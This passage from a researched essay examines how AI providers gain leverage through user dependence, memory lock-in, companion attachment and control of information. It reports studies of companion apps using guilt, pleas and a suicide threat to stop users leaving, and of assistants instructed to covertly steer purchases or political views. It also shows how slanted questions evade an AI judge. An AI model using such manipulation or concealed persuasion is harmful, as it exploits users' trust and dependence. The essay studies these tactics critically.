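Of these, dependence asymmetry best fits control of a service. The first two work largely through what the user believes, and the last concerns how a provider can use whatever leverage it has.

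The paper is conceptual, with no data on users, and its predictions have not yet been tested. One is that people's wellbeing rises as an assistant remembers more, then falls as they start to feel watched and dependent. Dorri and Zwick suggest comparing an assistant that keeps conversations for 30 days with one that keeps them for two years.

Better memory may not always bring leverage. A supermarket's loyalty scheme may record every purchase a customer has made in a decade, but she doesn't need the list. A provider gains leverage when the customer needs the record and cannot get it elsewhere. Dorri and Zwick allow for this when they say that switching costs should be lower where people can move their histories between services.

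### What users can take with them

In March 2026 two large providers made it easier to switch to their assistants. Anthropic opened memory import to free Claude users, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Adds Free Memory Feature and Import Tool to Lure ChatGPT Users* (2026). Later that month Google announced a similar tool for Gemini. Its announcement, *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026), acknowledges that starting again with an assistant that doesn't know you "can feel daunting".

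Both tools work by copy and paste. The new provider supplies a prompt requesting a list of everything the old assistant has stored about the user. She gives the prompt to the old assistant and pastes its answer into the new one. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* advertises that this takes under a minute. Gemini also accepts a full chat history, which the user downloads from ChatGPT or Claude and uploads as a compressed file of up to 5 GB. Users can export memories from Claude too. When Anthropic brought memory to its business plans, VentureBeat reported that users could download their memories project by project, although imports were still experimental.

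These tools lower switching costs. In the earlier example, the provider could take up to 70 from a user with a switching cost of 60 before a rival became the better choice. If importing her memory cuts that cost to 20, her outside option rises from 30 to 70, and the most the provider can take falls to 30.

The real reduction may be smaller for several reasons. The quick method relies on the old assistant to list everything it has stored, and the user may not notice what is missing. A chat archive is more complete, but it doesn't carry over her connected apps or her knowledge of how to phrase requests so that the old assistant gets them right. She also has to move the data herself because, as Android Authority noted, Gemini's tool has no direct link to other chatbots.

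According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, the tool is unavailable to work and school accounts, users under 18, and everyone in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The European exclusion is odd because European law already gives people a right to take their personal data to another service.

*The Memory Wars* (Brcic, 2025) calls memory the strongest form of lock-in so far, stronger than that of business software. The essay offers no measurements to support this, but it suggests some that researchers could make: how much work people lose after switching, how long they take to reach the same performance on the new service, and whether they stay longer with an assistant that has memory than with one that doesn't. These measurements are still needed because the "under a minute" figure covers only the time it takes to copy some text.

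Moving a record also leaves the original in place. Unless the translator deletes her old account, two companies now hold the message about her rent. Google says it uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training AI models. Portability therefore makes her less dependent on one provider but can leave more companies knowing her vulnerabilities. Deleting the record protects her from its misuse but also destroys what made the assistant useful. She would probably do best to keep her own copy and delete the provider's, if the provider allows both.

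### Emotional support as a good

Comfort and company are also goods that a provider can supply or withhold. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI sell them directly, and many people find them in general assistants too.

At least some users do benefit. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), Julian De Freitas and colleagues had participants talk to a companion chatbot every day for a week. On four of the seven days, participants were significantly less lonely after the chat than a control group. The control group also became less lonely over the week, perhaps because the daily check-ins felt caring.

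*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a longer trial, found less benefit. It compared people who spent at least ten minutes a day with a companion chatbot with people who played word games. Over three weeks, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health, although the chatbot users reported a stronger wish to connect with others on days 7 and 14. The average benefit may be modest or short-lived. But a provider's leverage over a particular person depends on what the companion is worth to that person, which can be far more than the average.

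*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these trials, tested whether regular use makes people dependent. It followed 981 adults who agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers, some of whom worked at OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics, which made nine groups. They measured emotional dependence by asking participants whether they felt distressed when separated from the chatbot and whether they felt they needed it.

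Most people showed little emotional dependence or problematic use, meaning compulsive use with harmful effects. After the first week, the average score was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, though the heaviest user averaged nearly 28. People who used it more ended the month lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less with other people. The regression coefficient for daily time was 0.10 for emotional dependence and 0.04 for problematic use.

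This doesn't establish that longer use caused the dependence. Fang and colleagues assigned the voice and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may have talked more. Every group used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain changes that all the groups shared. With time held constant, people who used the expressive voice were less dependent than people who typed. Among heavy users, those assigned non-personal topics became more dependent than those who chose their own, so dependence isn't limited to people who treat a chatbot as a confidant.

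At the start and end of the same trial, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that among those assigned personal topics, preference for humans fell by 10.3 per cent and preference for AI rose by 11.6 per cent. Among those who chose their own topics, preference for humans fell by 5.4 per cent and preference for AI rose by 9.5 per cent. Preferences hardly changed among those assigned non-personal topics.

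This comparison is stronger causal evidence than the one based on time, because participants got their topics at random. Shi and colleagues argue that each good experience makes people more likely to choose an AI again, and that this often starts by accident, for instance when a request for help with a tense email turns into a conversation about the colleague who caused it. They acknowledge that stated preferences may not match behaviour.

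The two papers don't necessarily conflict, even though people who discussed personal topics scored lower on emotional dependence, with time held constant, than people who chose their own topics. Someone can get into the habit of turning to an AI without feeling distressed when it is unavailable. In Emerson's terms, her alternatives may be weakening even if she doesn't want the AI any more than before. If she confides in her friends less, she may eventually find it harder to go back to them. The trial was too short to show whether this happens.

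### Making it hard to say goodbye

Companion apps often make money from subscriptions, advertising and purchases, so they have a reason to keep people talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when someone tries to end a conversation. In three sets of real chatbot conversations, users said goodbye in between 11.5 and 23.2 per cent of them, and were more likely to do so in long conversations.

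The researchers then tested six companion apps by saying goodbye to each one 200 times. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, the researchers sent a farewell, and two of them judged whether the reply was manipulative. They counted, for example, replies that made the user feel guilty or hinted at something she would miss. PolyBuzz produced such replies 59 per cent of the time, Talkie 57, Replika 31, Character.ai 26.5 and Chai 13.5. Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none.

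The paper's headline figure of 37.4 per cent leaves out Flourish, and including it would lower the average to about 31 per cent. Because the user was simulated and each conversation was new, the audit shows how these apps treat a newcomer, which may not be how they treat someone who has used them for a year.

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion the researchers had built, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies, with the neutral one worded slightly differently, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

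| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Description of grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Plea that the companion needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

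The hint kept people longest by making them curious. They didn't enjoy the conversation any more than people who got a neutral farewell. The hint didn't significantly affect their intention to quit, so a company would lose little by using it. The plea and the grabbed arm put people off much more. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three-quarters of them the participant said again that they wanted to go. Many kept talking only to be polite.

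These effects are large compared with a neutral goodbye, but even the most successful reply kept people for only about a minute and a half. Participants had no history with the companion and nothing to lose by closing the window, so the experiments show that an app can delay someone's exit without having leverage over them. The experiments did not test how well a plea would work on a person who had confided in the same companion for months.

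In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied people with that kind of attachment. They interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions when they were between 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats. Some had used companion apps, and others had used general assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

When one woman tried to end the relationship, her AI companion replied that it would kill itself if she left. Another woman had decided to delete her app after an exam, but its farewell made her "second-guess everything". A man who wanted to leave Kindroid kept going back because the animated characters seemed so lifelike. One participant said her companion started arguments and then blocked her. Making up quickly used up her daily free messages, and she then had to pay for more. This case shows leverage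 most directly, because the app withheld something she valued and getting it back led to a paywall.

Chen and Hiniker conclude that these products are designed to keep their users. The interviews are good evidence that people had these experiences, but weaker evidence of what the companies intended. The companion that threatened suicide was a character another user had created, based on a figure in a book who had a mental illness. De Freitas and colleagues also leave open whether manipulative replies come from deliberate instructions or from training. With 16 participants, some recruited because they had posted about their relationships online, the study cannot show how common these experiences are. The participants also chose which parts of their chats to share.

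### Changing a relationship from outside

A provider's greatest power over a user attached to an AI companion may be its ability to change the companion. Lange argues that this power is morally different from the power one friend has over another. He thinks the commitment and trust people expect in a personal relationship depend on three conditions: what each party contributes comes from within the relationship, no outsider can decide how either party behaves in it, and no outsider can replace either party while the relationship continues.

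Companions fail all three, because the provider controls how they behave and can put a new model behind the same name and chat history. Lange calls this *unilateral relationship revision power*, and the user cannot hold the provider to account for it by talking to the companion. Replika's users experienced this in February 2023, and ChatGPT's users experienced a milder version in April 2025. In 2023 and 2024, Character.AI gradually tightened its content filters without notice, and characters that people had talked to for months became evasive or refused to discuss subjects they had discussed before.

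Lange argues first that a company that deliberately encourages people to rely on it takes on obligations to them. He imagines a financial firm that scripts its advisers' every friendly gesture so that clients confide in them. The firm cannot later say that it never promised anything. He also argues that the firm does something wrong by encouraging expectations of personal loyalty that its structure prevents it from meeting, even if it gives notice and pays compensation. He thinks this wrong can be outweighed.

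He describes three consequences for the user. Her companion expresses care, but nobody in the conversation has committed to anything. A company outside the conversation decides what to do with the weaknesses she reveals. And if an update hurts her, nobody in the conversation can apologise for it, and restoring the old version would only be another product decision.

Lange argues that even users who know they are dealing with a company's product cannot hold the company to account by talking to the product. Lange illustrates this with *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano secretly supplies the words that Christian uses to woo Roxane. If Roxane found out, she would understand her situation better, but she still could not hold Cyrano to account by talking to Christian.

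It is less clear why accountability has to come from within the conversation. A bank's customers can complain to the bank or a regulator, and they don't mind that they can't complain to the cash machine. Lange would say that a cash machine doesn't invite friendship, and he accepts that when office software fails, the people who rely on it are disappointed rather than wronged. His argument is therefore strongest against products that sell a relationship, such as Replika, whose slogan is "The AI companion who cares". He applies a weaker version to general assistants whose providers know that people use them as companions and allow it.

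The power to revise a companion can also protect people. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which a mother alleges that her 14-year-old son withdrew from his life offline after becoming attached to a Character.AI persona, and then died by suicide. A provider that could not change its characters could not respond to such a case. Lange's view allows such changes, because a serious danger can outweigh the wrong of making them. It also implies that the provider should explain the change to the people it affects and help them through it.

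### When a model or service ends

Withdrawing a model or closing a service leaves the user with even less. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to research that Nguyen and colleagues cite. An export file would have preserved their conversations, but it could not have let users continue them in the same voice.

Users of general assistants now react in similar ways. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, some because they had grown attached to the older model's manner, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired the model again in February 2026.

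The August episode shows that users can have leverage when enough of them complain at once, as Emerson's theory suggests. But they won only a delay, and OpenAI decided that people who wanted the model back now had to pay. This doesn't mean that OpenAI removed the model to sell it back, since running old models costs money and a provider can have good reasons to stop. Whatever the reason, a user who wanted GPT-4o had to accept OpenAI's terms or find another company that OpenAI still allowed to offer it.

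### Can users simply leave?

A natural objection is that users can leave. Rival assistants are a few clicks away, and several are free. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps lose a large share of their users over time, and six of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants had ended their relationships. People who stay may also like the service. Nguyen and colleagues stress that relying on an AI for comfort isn't in itself harmful.

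The objection works well for someone like the translator's brother, who asks for a recipe now and then, but less well for people with more to lose, who are the ones a provider has leverage over. We can infer from a high departure rate that the typical user can leave, but we learn little about those who stay. Leaving also may not restore what a user has lost. Someone who quits Replika because an update changed her companion doesn't get the old one back.

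Users who can leave protect those who can't, as long as the provider has to treat everyone alike. Suppose a service has 1,000 users. As in the earlier example, it can charge up to 15 to each of the 900 who could switch easily, and up to 70 to each of the 100 who could not. If it must charge everyone the same price, it earns the most by charging 15, which brings in 15,000. Charging 70 would drive away the 900 and bring in only 7,000. The 100 dependent users therefore pay 15 each, although the service could charge them up to 70 if it could set their price separately.

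This protection can fail in two ways. First, if more than about 214 of the 1,000 users become dependent, the provider earns more by charging 70 and losing everyone else. Second, if the provider learns which users are stuck, it could charge them 70 and everyone else 15, and earn 20,500. An assistant's memory is a good source of this information, since it may record that a user has no one else to talk to or has tried to leave and come back. Dorri and Zwick warn that firms could use such records to set prices by what each person seems willing to pay. A ban on using personal conversations to set prices or limits would therefore help dependent users even if it didn't make leaving easier.

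A user can also reduce the problem by running a companion on her own computer and controlling its settings, because, as Lange points out, no provider can then revise it. But she has to maintain it herself, which many people would rather not do.

### When dependence is acceptable

People depend on electricity companies, and few think they should generate their own power to be free. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a 2024 report by Iason Gabriel and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities, takes a similar view of assistants. It distinguishes emotional dependence from *material* dependence, in which a user would face practical difficulties without the assistant. In its example, a visually impaired person decides not to join a programme that would help him get around the city, because his assistant already does this and he expects it to continue.

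His choice is fine as long as the assistant keeps working. The report's concern is that a developer may let people arrange their lives around a product, then discontinue it without taking responsibility for the consequences. On this view, material dependence can be acceptable if the developer accepts a duty to maintain the functions people need. Giving up the freedom the tool adds, in case it disappears, could easily leave him worse off.

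Lange's proposals suggest what such a duty might include. Providers would notify users before an update that changes how a system behaves, let them delay it for a time, let them take their history elsewhere, and help them move when a service closes. He also wants independent reviews of updates that affect established relationships and limits on making money from intimate disclosures. These proposals would need an added commitment to fair prices, because a service can continue indefinitely on steadily worsening terms.

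A commitment of this kind reduces a provider's leverage without making the user any less dependent. If the translator's switching cost is 60, her provider can take up to 70. Suppose a contract limits it to 20 over the same period. She still needs the service as much as before, because leaving would get her only 30, but the provider can no longer use most of that need against her. This works only if she can enforce the contract. If the promise is in terms of service that the provider can rewrite next month, the provider keeps nearly all its leverage.

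Emotional dependence is harder to make safe by contract. A contract can require a navigation tool to recognise kerbs and crossings, but it is hard to define what makes a companion feel like the same person. A provider could even be wrong to promise to keep a companion unchanged if the companion encourages a user to withdraw from her friends. The most a provider can sensibly guarantee may be advance notice of changes and help finding support elsewhere.

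Even a sincere and enforceable commitment may fail if the company runs out of money. Brcic recalls that when the genetic testing firm 23andMe went bankrupt, people feared that their genetic data would be auctioned. A provider of an essential assistant could prepare by setting aside funds for a transition period, arranging for another company to take over the service, and giving users a way to retrieve and delete their records before anyone buys them.

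## How does control of information create leverage?

Control of information can give an AI provider leverage even over users who would refuse to go along if they understood what was happening. If a translator's provider doubles its price, she knows what staying will cost her. If the provider instead takes money from a dictionary publisher, and its assistant starts to favour that publisher's products, she may lose just as much without knowing that anything has changed.

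Control of information gives a provider leverage only over someone who needs the information and doesn't get it elsewhere. For example, a slanted newspaper has little influence over someone who also reads three others.

Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to suggest a hotel in Lisbon. Whoever controls the assistant can steer her in four ways:

- *Choosing what to show.* The assistant leaves out the hotel that would suit her best.
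- *Framing.* It includes that hotel but gives it one flat sentence and a warning about street noise, while another gets a warm paragraph.
- *Choosing what to ask.* It asks whether she would prefer a pool or a gym, when what she cares about most is a short walk to the station.
- *Knowing more about her than she knows about it.* Its records may show that she is tired, rarely compares prices and travels on expenses. She doesn't know who pays the provider or what instructions the assistant has.

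A second source weakens all four. A guidebook would list the missing hotel, reviews would describe it more fully, and a friend might ask about the station. Comparing sources would also show her that the first one was biased. A person with only one source has nothing to correct it against and no warning that it is biased. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) points out that even a user who recognises a promotion inside an answer can't see what the answer would have contained without it, and so doesn't know how far to discount it.

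A second source may be free and one click away, but the traveller has no reason to look for it while her answer seems complete. To be a useful check, it also has to be independent of the first, because two assistants that read the same web pages can make the same mistake. Qiu and Mei cite an experiment in which doctored pages made Bing 2.5 times as likely to recommend a particular product.

### An experiment with sponsored books

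*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how far an assistant can steer a purchase. In two experiments, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it. Software randomly picked a fifth of the books each person saw to be sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

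One group used an ordinary search engine that put sponsored books at the top of each page. The other four groups talked to an assistant running on one of five models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b, Claude Opus 4.5 or DeepSeek v3.2. For one of these groups, the assistant listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. For another, the researchers told the assistant to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. A third group's assistant had the same instructions, but people were warned that it would promote some books, and those books were labeled "Sponsored". For the last group, the researchers told the assistant to persuade people and to hide that it was doing so.

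Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. They could then keep their book or take $1 instead. Finally, the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book (%) | Noticed any bias (%) | Detection accuracy (%) | Kept the book over $1 (%) | Change after the reveal (points) |
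|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4 | 11.7 | 2.9 | 33.1 | −1.2 |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8 | 10.7 | 3.6 | 30.3 | −3.2 |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2 | 22.3 | 17.9 | 37.6 | −5.2 |
| Persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5 | 39.9 | 35.1 | 38.7 | −5.0 |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7 | 14.6 | 9.5 | 38.2 | −5.2 |

Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored, counting zero for anyone who noticed nothing.

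Moving from search to chat made little difference by itself, since chance could explain the gap between 22.4 and 26.8 per cent. Telling the same models to persuade raised the figure to 61.2 per cent. The models were equally capable in both conditions, but somebody else had given them a different goal. The results didn't differ reliably from one model to another. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in politics. Voters who discussed a policy with a model moved 3.5 percentage points towards its position, but the effect disappeared when the same models talked naturally, without steering.

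Capability still matters, because a model can talk a reader out of a book, which a search page can't do. The persuading models wrote about 67 more words on each sponsored book than on each of the others, and often tied it to tastes the reader had mentioned. They rarely made plainly false claims. The tactics that best predicted success were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so this is a correlation, but it suggests that fact-checking the praise for a sponsored book would miss much of the steering.

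Framing can also influence people without a conversation. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four debated topics, some with an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. Readers' attitudes shifted towards the view the summary stressed. A summary at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than one in the middle, but had no greater effect on what people intended to do.

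In Salvi and colleagues' study, fewer than one in four participants noticed bias when the assistant openly promoted certain books, but those who did usually identified the right ones. Concealing the persuasion made it about as hard to notice as a search ranking, but also reduced the sponsor's gain over neutral placement in chat by about 60 per cent.

The groups kept their books at similar rates, and chance could explain the differences. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the assistant had really convinced people. After learning about the sponsorship, some people in every chat group changed their minds, but most of those who had kept their book still kept it.

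The conviction may be weaker than this suggests. The sponsored books were chosen at random from those that matched the reader's request, so they were probably about as suitable as the rest, and being steered towards one did the reader little harm. About two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to their book, although the books sold for $7.40 on average, so many of them can't have cared much which book they got. A sponsor with a worse or more expensive product might meet more resistance or do more harm, but we can't tell which from this experiment.

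Salvi and colleagues also asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere. This made the assistant their only source, which should give it the most leverage. The 61 per cent figure is therefore best read as an estimate for people who rely on an assistant alone. Shoppers who also read reviews may be harder to influence.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

An assistant that people use for months has far more chances to influence them than one that helps them choose a single book. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what a provider could do with those chances. They built an assistant, recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and had them use it for four weeks to get to know it.

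They then randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups. For 1,422 of them, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. For eight weeks, it was to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant. At the end, they assigned one of these two groups, made up of 632 people, a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

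Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while the one overt conversation moved them roughly ten times as much, by 0.36 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues also treated one survey question, on paying every adult $1,500 a month, as if it were a ballot. The overt conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points, compared with one point for the covert campaign, which was too small a shift to distinguish from zero.

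The assistant had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 per cent of the treated group's conversations, and after five weeks only a third of that group had seen a mention. The researchers then added an economics story and some suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40 per cent of treated users still never encountered the subject. The assistant argued its assigned side to only 44 per cent of treated users.

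Users still noticed it slightly. They were more likely than people with the ordinary assistant to call theirs biased and less willing to keep using it, each by a little over a tenth of a standard deviation. But they trusted it just as much and sent about as many messages.

When few conversations offer an opening for a claim, a provider can insert it into unrelated ones. In May 2025, people who asked Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, about baseball or sinus treatments got replies that also made claims about an alleged genocide of white South Africans. The claims reached people who had never raised the subject, but they had so little to do with the questions that people noticed, and the *New York Times* soon wrote about them. Velez and colleagues' assistant was much harder to spot but reached few people. Neither case shows that a provider can get wide reach and secrecy together.

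Noticing that an assistant slants its information protects users only if they can act on what they notice. Someone who sees her assistant begin to push a cause can usually switch to another. But if the assistant also holds her client records and years of notes, she may stay even though she dislikes the slant. An AI system that people depend on for a service can therefore keep the leverage it gets from controlling information, even after users notice the slant.

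### Why the two results differ

One overt conversation about basic income also had a large effect, so the difference between shopping and politics does not fully explain the gap. Three other differences might explain it, though researchers have tested some much more than others.

The best-tested explanation is that users may rarely raise the subject themselves. Everyone in the book experiment had come for a book, so every conversation was an opportunity. If rarity were the whole explanation, people who heard the covert argument should have changed their views about as much as those who had the overt conversation. Velez and colleagues tested this in a pre-registered analysis. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of hearing the assigned argument by 51 percentage points, so they divided the average effect by 0.51 to estimate the effect on those it reached. The result, 0.068 standard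 deviations, is less than a fifth of the overt effect. In another pre-registered test, people whose earlier chats had offered more openings heard 2.4 times as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their views changed no more.

A pilot study, which was not pre-registered, suggests that the covert chats in the main experiment needed more direct discussion of their subject. In the pilot, users were paid to discuss social media with an assistant that secretly favoured it, and opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a balanced assistant. Secrecy therefore did little to prevent persuasion when the conversation was about the subject. In the main experiment, the sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, against 212 in the overt chat. A passing remark in a conversation about a household budget probably says too little to change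 many minds, however often it comes up.

Another possible explanation is that people's views are more settled on some topics than on others. Few readers have a firm opinion about a novel they have never heard of. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected Americans' views on it to be fairly unsettled, and they expect smaller effects on more polarised issues. Their only evidence for this is an after-the-fact comparison of people with stronger and weaker views on basic income. Among those with stronger views, the covert effect was no smaller, and the overt effect was smaller in only some versions of the analysis. No study has yet given an assistant the same covert instruction on both an issue where views are settled and one where they are not.

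The third difference is whether people had to choose immediately. Readers picked a book within minutes, with the assistant's description in front of them, whereas nobody had to do anything about basic income. Neither team varied the timing of a decision, so this explanation is untested. Some evidence suggests that the effects fade. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the day before the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099, but this comparison was also made after the fact and between groups that were not randomised. In the social media pilot, the shift of 0.17 fell to 0.10 after three weeks and to about 0.03 after nine.

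Discussing a choice with someone just before they make it doesn't always influence it, though. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT and some with another person, but neither conversation changed how people split the money.

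If these explanations are roughly right, a provider has most leverage when a user is undecided, asks about the thing the provider wants to influence, and acts on the answer straight away. Buying headphones, booking a hotel and choosing a plumber all fit this description, but voting seldom does yet. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, which found that about 0.01 per cent asked for a voting recommendation. The users who did ask would be much easier to steer than the rest, and there would still be many of them across hundreds of millions of conversations.

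### Steering by asking

An assistant can also steer someone before it recommends anything. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Li (2026) studied this with simulated shoppers, so the evidence shows that the method can work, but not how often it would work on real people.

In one of Li's examples, two pairs of headphones cost about the same and have equal battery life. Pair B is much more comfortable, and pair A is much better on another quality. The assistant asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more. Consider two shoppers who both truthfully answer "comfort":

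| Shopper | Weight on comfort | Weight on the quality nobody asked about | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Second | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

Both shoppers put the remaining 0.10 on battery life. The assistant recommends B to both, which is right for the second shopper and wrong for the first. The two conversations are identical, so nobody could tell from reading them which shopper had been badly served.

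Li then ran 40 test cases in which one model asked the question and a separate recommender, which didn't know who the sponsor was, picked the product. With neutral questions, the recommender picked the sponsored product 40 per cent of the time. Telling the questioner that the platform would profit from a sale, while also telling it to stay helpful, changed nothing. Telling it to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's raised the figure to 70 per cent. This left the simulated shopper worse off in 12 cases and better off in none.

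The null result for the mild instruction matters as much as the effect of the harsh one, because it means the model didn't turn a commercial interest into slanted questions on its own. Real shoppers could also protect themselves, as Li's could not, by mentioning what they care about without being asked. That is easy for someone who has bought headphones before, but harder for a first-time buyer of life insurance, who may rely on the assistant to tell her which features exist.

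### What each side knows

A provider that runs advertising can learn a lot from what users type. According to Qiu and Mei's survey of company documents from May 2026, Microsoft chooses advertisements in Copilot using the whole conversation, OpenAI may use past chats to personalise advertisements in ChatGPT, and Meta may use conversations with its AI to target advertisements across its other apps. Google uses both the user's question and the AI's answer, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026).

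These companies generally keep paid content visibly separate from the answer. OpenAI says advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and Anthropic says Claude will not carry any. Qiu and Mei found no documented product that sold space inside the generated text. Advertising in assistants is therefore closer to Salvi and colleagues' placement condition, which had little effect, than to their persuasion condition.

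The user sees the assistant's words but not its instructions, so she has to take what it says on trust. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) argues that conflicts of interest are likely when users don't know an assistant's incentives. It proposes giving assistants duties like those of a lawyer or financial adviser, who must disclose a conflict, remove it or decline the work.

It is still unclear how much a provider gains from knowing its users well. In the book experiment, tailoring a description to the reader's stated tastes was one of the three tactics that best predicted success, but the models knew only what each reader had typed in the last few minutes. Salvi and colleagues expect that matching sponsored products to people's preferences would work even better. Covert persuasion had little effect in Velez and colleagues' study, even though users could bring a summary of their preferences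 from another assistant and had a month to build up trust.

### Does disclosure help?

Regulators have mostly responded by requiring labels. The US Federal Trade Commission has held since 2015 that advertising is deceptive if it misleads people into thinking it is independent. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) applies this policy to chatbots. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI.

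Telling people they are talking to an AI seems to do nothing to protect them from being persuaded. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without an AI label and by 13.1 with one. Nearly everyone already knew it was an AI. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would take and the order to hide its aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points.

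A warning about chatbot persuasion can work about as well without saying which side the chatbot will take. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that chatbots can have instructions to persuade and may present one side of an issue. This warning cut the change in political attitudes by about half, and also telling people which side the chatbot would take had no detectable additional effect.

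Warnings did much less in two other settings. In the book experiment, the warning and labels together lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent, which could be due to chance. The uncertainty range includes a fall of 15 points, so the labels may have helped somewhat. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real quarrel with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust it a little less, but they remained just as sure that they had been right and were no more willing to make amends.

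One explanation would fit all four results. A warning tells people to discount what they hear, which helps if they have something else to rely on. People with a view on housing policy can fall back on it, but people looking at five unfamiliar novels have only the assistant's descriptions. In a quarrel, people can fall back on their own view, but that is the view the flattery encourages. If this explanation is right, a warning does little without a second source. No experiment has tested this, but Salvi and colleagues' design could be adapted to let some of the people who see the labels also read independent reviews.

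Warnings may also lead people to discount good information along with bad. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that short messages portraying ChatGPT as biased against a person's own party made it 28 per cent less effective at correcting mistaken beliefs. A politician could use the same method to discredit accurate answers. Companies may also be dishonest when they disclose their systems' instructions, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

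Audits don't depend on users noticing anything. Velez and colleagues observe that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can send the chatbot the same prompts every week and look for changes. This should catch a slant that reaches everyone, but would be worse at finding one that appears only for users with a certain history. Slanted questions are harder to catch if auditors look only at the final recommendation. In Li's test, an AI judge checked 20 recommendations that followed slanted questions and rated all of them consistent with what the shopper had said, including five that had left the shopper clearly worse off. The judge caught the problem only on a separate measure of whether the question had covered the qualities on which the products differed.

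## How does control of the environment create leverage?

A person's environment here means the options open to her and the money, time or effort each one requires. Someone who can change either of these can change what she does without changing her beliefs or tastes. A good second source can correct slanted information, but it does little against this kind of control.

Software can remove an option, as Meta's boundary around avatars did, or add one. It can also order options, which makes the ones further down slower to find, or penalise users for choosing some of them. Suppose a translator would be $10 better off if she cancelled a subscription. She would cancel if it took one click, but if it takes a phone call that she would pay $15 to avoid, she keeps the subscription, even though nobody has tried to persuade her.

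### Rules that nobody can break

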